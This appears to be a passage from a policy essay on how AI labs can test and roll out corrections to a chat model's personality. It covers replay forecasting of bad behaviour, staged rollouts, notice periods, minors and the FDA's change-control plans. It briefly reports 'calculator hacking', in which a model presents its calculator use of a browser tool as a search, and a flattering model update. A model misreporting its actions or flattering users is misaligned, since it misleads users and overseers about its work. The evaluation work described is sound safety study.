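Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared replay's forecasts with what happened after release. When the rate of a bad behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

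Some errors were far larger. In "calculator hacking", the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. On average, replay was also no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many barely changed.

Replay would not fully test a value correction. OpenAI used it to track 20 kinds of bad behavior, so a lab would also need graders for the good behaviors it wants to keep, such as patience with repeated questions. Replay produces only one new reply, which can show that the new version answers a lonely person more frankly but not how that person would react. Williams and colleagues also left out API traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A lab that used the same data would not discover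 that a correction breaks an API customer's parser.

Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, but a failure that rare could still happen up to 5,000 times a day on a service with a billion daily messages.

Invented conversations can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI tests its models with simulated users who talk at length about self-harm, mental health or their reliance on the model, and it grades every reply instead of only the last. A lab without permission to use its customers' chats could also replay public ones. When OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

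### Testing with people who depend on the model

Clinicians can judge whether a reply is appropriate, but they cannot tell a lab what a particular user would lose. To find out, the lab could recruit and pay several dozen adults who rely on the model in different ways, and give them the new version for two weeks while keeping the old one available. A novelist would continue a chapter, a developer would run existing software with the new version, and someone who uses the model as a companion would talk to it as usual. A clinician would be on call, and participants could stop at any time.

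The participants should not have a veto, because some of their complaints will be about the correction itself. A writer might complain that the model no longer calls every chapter brilliant, which means the correction is working, or that it can no longer keep a character's dialect consistent, which is a regression. To tell these complaints apart, the lab could show reviewers replies from both versions without saying which version wrote each one.

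### From a preview to a new default

People who choose to try a change keep some control over it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* cites research in which opt-in rollouts with clear settings helped people adapt and reduced their resistance. But people who volunteer for a preview tend to like new things, so their approval does not predict how users attached to the current model will react, and a preview is more useful for finding failures.

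Next, the lab randomly assigns a small share of users to the new version and compares them with similar people on the old one. Each person should stay on one version throughout, since a companion whose character changed from day to day could be more upsetting than either version. Approval ratings would be a poor measure here, as they were in April 2025. OpenAI has AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then check whether the model did something wrong. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. The company uses mood only to find conversations worth examining. Training models to avoid displeasing anyone could bring the flattery back.

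The lab also has to wait long enough between stages for problems to appear. OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem with its flattering update in April 2025. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 began reaching paying users on October 7, 2026, and free users only a day later.

If the lab switches people in random order, it can also learn how the change affects them. It could survey volunteers about loneliness, sleep and work before the rollout, then compare those who have switched with those still waiting. None of the GPT-4o studies could make that comparison.

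A company can roll out a correction gradually by extending it to more people over time or by changing the model in small steps. The first approach, with one announced switch for each person, avoids several problems with the second. If a company reduced flattery by a tenth each week without announcing it, there might be less protest, but users who noticed would not know whether they were imagining it, and nobody would know to save a conversation or say goodbye. Developers would have to retest their software ten times, and most of the flaw would remain for weeks.

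Once the new version is the default, the lab can offer existing users legacy access until a date it announces at the start. The old version should keep any emergency fix. OpenAI recommends that developers run typical requests through both models and compare the results, speed and cost before switching.

When a lab retires a flawed model, it could make a narrow exception for researchers who want to study it. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a notice of a similar exception, in which GPT-5.6 Sol will stay available through Daybreak Blue, a separate security offering, after it leaves ChatGPT.

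### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

Until the flattery episode, OpenAI's release-blocking safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release too. It would do so on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised:

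- to give more weight to hands-on testing before any user received a model;
- to improve its automated tests and A/B experiments, and to test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates;
- to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI has done part of this. With the October 2025 update, it introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health and published results for the old and new default models. It also announces small changes it might once have left unmentioned. In March 2026, for example, it published a note on an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that improved its tone in follow-ups and reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

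Disclosure has been uneven, however. OpenAI reported the January 2026 cut in GPT-5.2's reasoning time in a note dated February 4. Its notes on the 2026 style updates describe improvements but no known limitations. ChatGPT's release notes for autumn 2026 mention opt-in previews and betas of product features, but no preview or beta of a change in the model's manner.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm than the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. The company said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the results differed.

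The 2025 promise was meant to cover situations like this, where one test suggests a problem but results from real users look good. But the 2026 experiments counted bad replies, whereas the 2025 A/B test mostly measured whether people liked the model. OpenAI also makes its simulated conversations deliberately difficult, so a model can do worse on them without doing worse in ordinary use.

But an experiment with real users can easily miss a change in something rare. By OpenAI's 2025 estimate, 0.05% of messages show possible signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. If each version in an experiment received a million messages, only about 500 of them would show such signs. If the failure rate on those messages doubled from 1% to 2%, there would be 10 bad replies instead of 5, which could be chance. A much larger experiment could detect the difference, but OpenAI did not report the size of its experiment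 alongside the result. OpenAI also never specified in its promise how large a decline would block a release, so it may have kept the promise as worded. But it again let reassuring results from users outweigh a warning from another test.

### How much notice to give

A simple model shows how the severity of a flaw affects the best length of notice. Say that the flaw does $h$ units of harm per user each day, and that changing the model without warning does $c$ units per user. With $n$ days' notice, people can prepare, and the harm from the change falls to $c\,e^{-n/T}$. $T$ is the number of days that reduces it to about 37% of $c$. The flaw stays in place during the notice period, so the total harm is

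$$C(n) = hn + c\,e^{-n/T}$$

Another day of notice adds $h$ and saves about $\frac{c}{T}e^{-n/T}$. The saving shrinks as the notice gets longer, and total harm is lowest when the two are equal:

$$n^* = T\ln\frac{c}{Th}$$

If $c$ is no greater than $Th$, even the first day of notice does at least as much harm as it prevents, so the lab should make the change immediately.

With $c = 1$ and $T = 30$, a flaw of $h = 0.01$ does as much harm in 100 days as an abrupt change does at once, and the best notice period is about 36 days. For a flaw of $h = 0.05$, it is best to make the change immediately.

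| Notice | Total harm, $h = 0.01$ | Total harm, $h = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 days | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| 36 days | 0.66 | 2.10 |
| 90 days | 0.95 | 4.55 |
| 180 days | 1.80 | 9.00 |

OpenAI usually gives developers at least six months' notice, which is much too long for either flaw. With these values of $c$ and $T$, six months is about right only when $h$ is near 0.0001, meaning the flaw would take 10,000 days to do as much harm as an abrupt change. A rate of harm that low may be realistic for a model that is merely old.

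In this model, longer notice is not always better for people who adapt more slowly, because each day of notice helps them less. With $h = 0.01$ and $c = 1$, the best notice period is at most 37 days for any $T$, and it falls to zero when $T$ reaches 100.

The model's most important omission is that the two harms fall on different people. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 10 each suffer one unit of harm a day from the flaw, and another 100 would each suffer 10 units from an abrupt change. The averages are again $h = 0.01$ and $c = 1$, so the model gives 36 days. Each of the 100 dependent users then suffers 3 units instead of 10, but each of the 10 users harmed by the flaw suffers 36 units to spare them. The lower total doesn't make this fair, and adding up units makes little sense if some of the 10 might die.

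An emergency fix can help both groups. If it prevents 80% of the flaw's harm, $h$ falls to 0.002 and the best notice period rises to 84 days. Each of the 10 now suffers about 17 units of harm, and each dependent user less than 1. This calculation ignores that a fix such as a router can itself upset dependent users, but it shows why the lab should protect people at risk before it decides how long to wait.

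The formula also assumes that enough notice would remove nearly all the harm of a change. Someone grieving for a companion may suffer much of that harm however early the warning comes. If notice can relieve only half of the harm, the best notice period for the milder flaw falls from 36 days to 15. The formula leaves out people who never read the announcement, people who start depending on the flaw during the notice period, and distress from the announcement itself. The studies of Replika and GPT-4o do not provide values for $h$, $c$ or $T$, so a lab could use the formula to examine its reasoning but not to calculate a date.

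### Minors and people in crisis

A lab should not give minors legacy access to behavior that it considers unsafe for them. OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. If an AI companion had been doing either, the lab could stop that behavior immediately and leave the rest of the conversation open for a few more days. The teenager would get a plain explanation, time to say goodbye, and help finding a trusted adult or a clinician. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18. The tests cover topics such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, but not how teenagers react when a model changes.

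The lab should immediately correct any dangerous reply to people in crisis and, as far as it can identify them, keep them out of randomized experiments. A sudden change of tone can feel like rejection, so the model that takes over should explain the switch and handle the rest of the conversation.

The date of a change matters too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on a Friday, the day before Valentine's Day. When some users consider a model their partner, a company could easily choose another date.

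### Farewells and saved histories

One #keep4o user wrote of their GPT-4o companion, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts about lost companions and found that users who had chosen the ending themselves reached closure more easily, though people who choose to leave may already be less attached. They propose designing endings around closure, restoration, practice and relatedness, so that people can apply what they learned with a companion to their relationships with others.

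A company could let each user choose the day of the ending within the notice period. The security guard who talks to Theo after night shifts might choose a Sunday, tell Theo how the sister's recovery has gone, and save the conversation. Some companion apps beg users to stay when they say goodbye, and Theo should not do this to the guard. No study has tested whether a farewell like this reduces grief.

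The company also has to decide what happens to users' conversations with the old model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it set existing conversations with the model to continue on newer models by default. A company could instead make old conversations read-only and let users decide whether to start new ones.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* recommends archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship to another model. An export could include conversations, saved memories and custom instructions, in a form that both people and software can read. A novelist could use it to continue a book elsewhere. The guard could use the same file to rebuild Theo on another service, which might be a comfort or start another cycle of failed repairs. The company should leave that choice to the user but make clear that another model will not behave the same way. The file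 would also contain private details about the guard's sister, so it needs careful protection.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI face a related problem, because retraining can improve a device or make it unsafe. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without seeking permission for each one.

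FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer's plan describe each planned change, explain how the change will be developed and tested and what results would be acceptable, and assess the benefits and risks. The agency kept these three parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The tests must also cover features that the change could affect by accident. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and leave the device as it was. The manufacturer must also plan how to inform users. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

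A lab could adopt much of this for value corrections, especially the rule that the manufacturer compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. If a lab compared each version only with the previous one, small losses could add up. For example, if each update were allowed to lower a model's score for patience by 2 points, the fifth could leave it 10 points below the original even though each update passed its test.

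The comparison with medical devices is imperfect. A device manufacturer's plan covers specific changes that the manufacturer foresees, and it must keep the device within its intended use. A chat model has many uses, and its developer may discover a flaw such as flattery only after release. The lab could still set general limits in advance, such as how much worse the model may become at recognizing a crisis while it learns to disagree more. The FDA can also take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan. If no regulator had to approve a lab's plan for its chat model's personality, users would have to rely on the lab to follow it.

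### Two objections to staging

Every week of testing leaves people exposed to a flaw the lab already knows about. This is a serious problem because the lab will tend to underestimate harm that users do not notice, and it may earn more from a model that people enjoy. The lab should therefore set the deadline when it grades the flaw, and only someone outside the product team should be able to extend it. If an emergency fix cannot reduce a severe harm enough, the lab should skip most of the steps and accept the damage to dependent users. For milder flaws, testing can delay help, but it can also prevent harm, because a hurried correction could go wrong just as the flattering update of April 2025 did.

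The other objection is that legacy access deepens the attachment it is supposed to ease. Deeper attachment could explain why #keep4o posts peaked when OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o, but so could the fact that the removal was permanent. Still, the subscribers who had asked OpenAI for more time to move their work had little reason to start moving it without an end date.

In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on AI companions, offering users a way back reduced mourning, but in the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read, hope of a return kept some users from moving on. Both findings could hold if the offer helps only while users can actually return. Users should be able to go back during the preview and the small release, while the lab is still deciding. Once the lab has switched the default, it should close legacy access to new users and keep to the end date it announced. It would extend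 that date if the new version proved harmful, but extending it because of protest alone would give users a reason to keep waiting.
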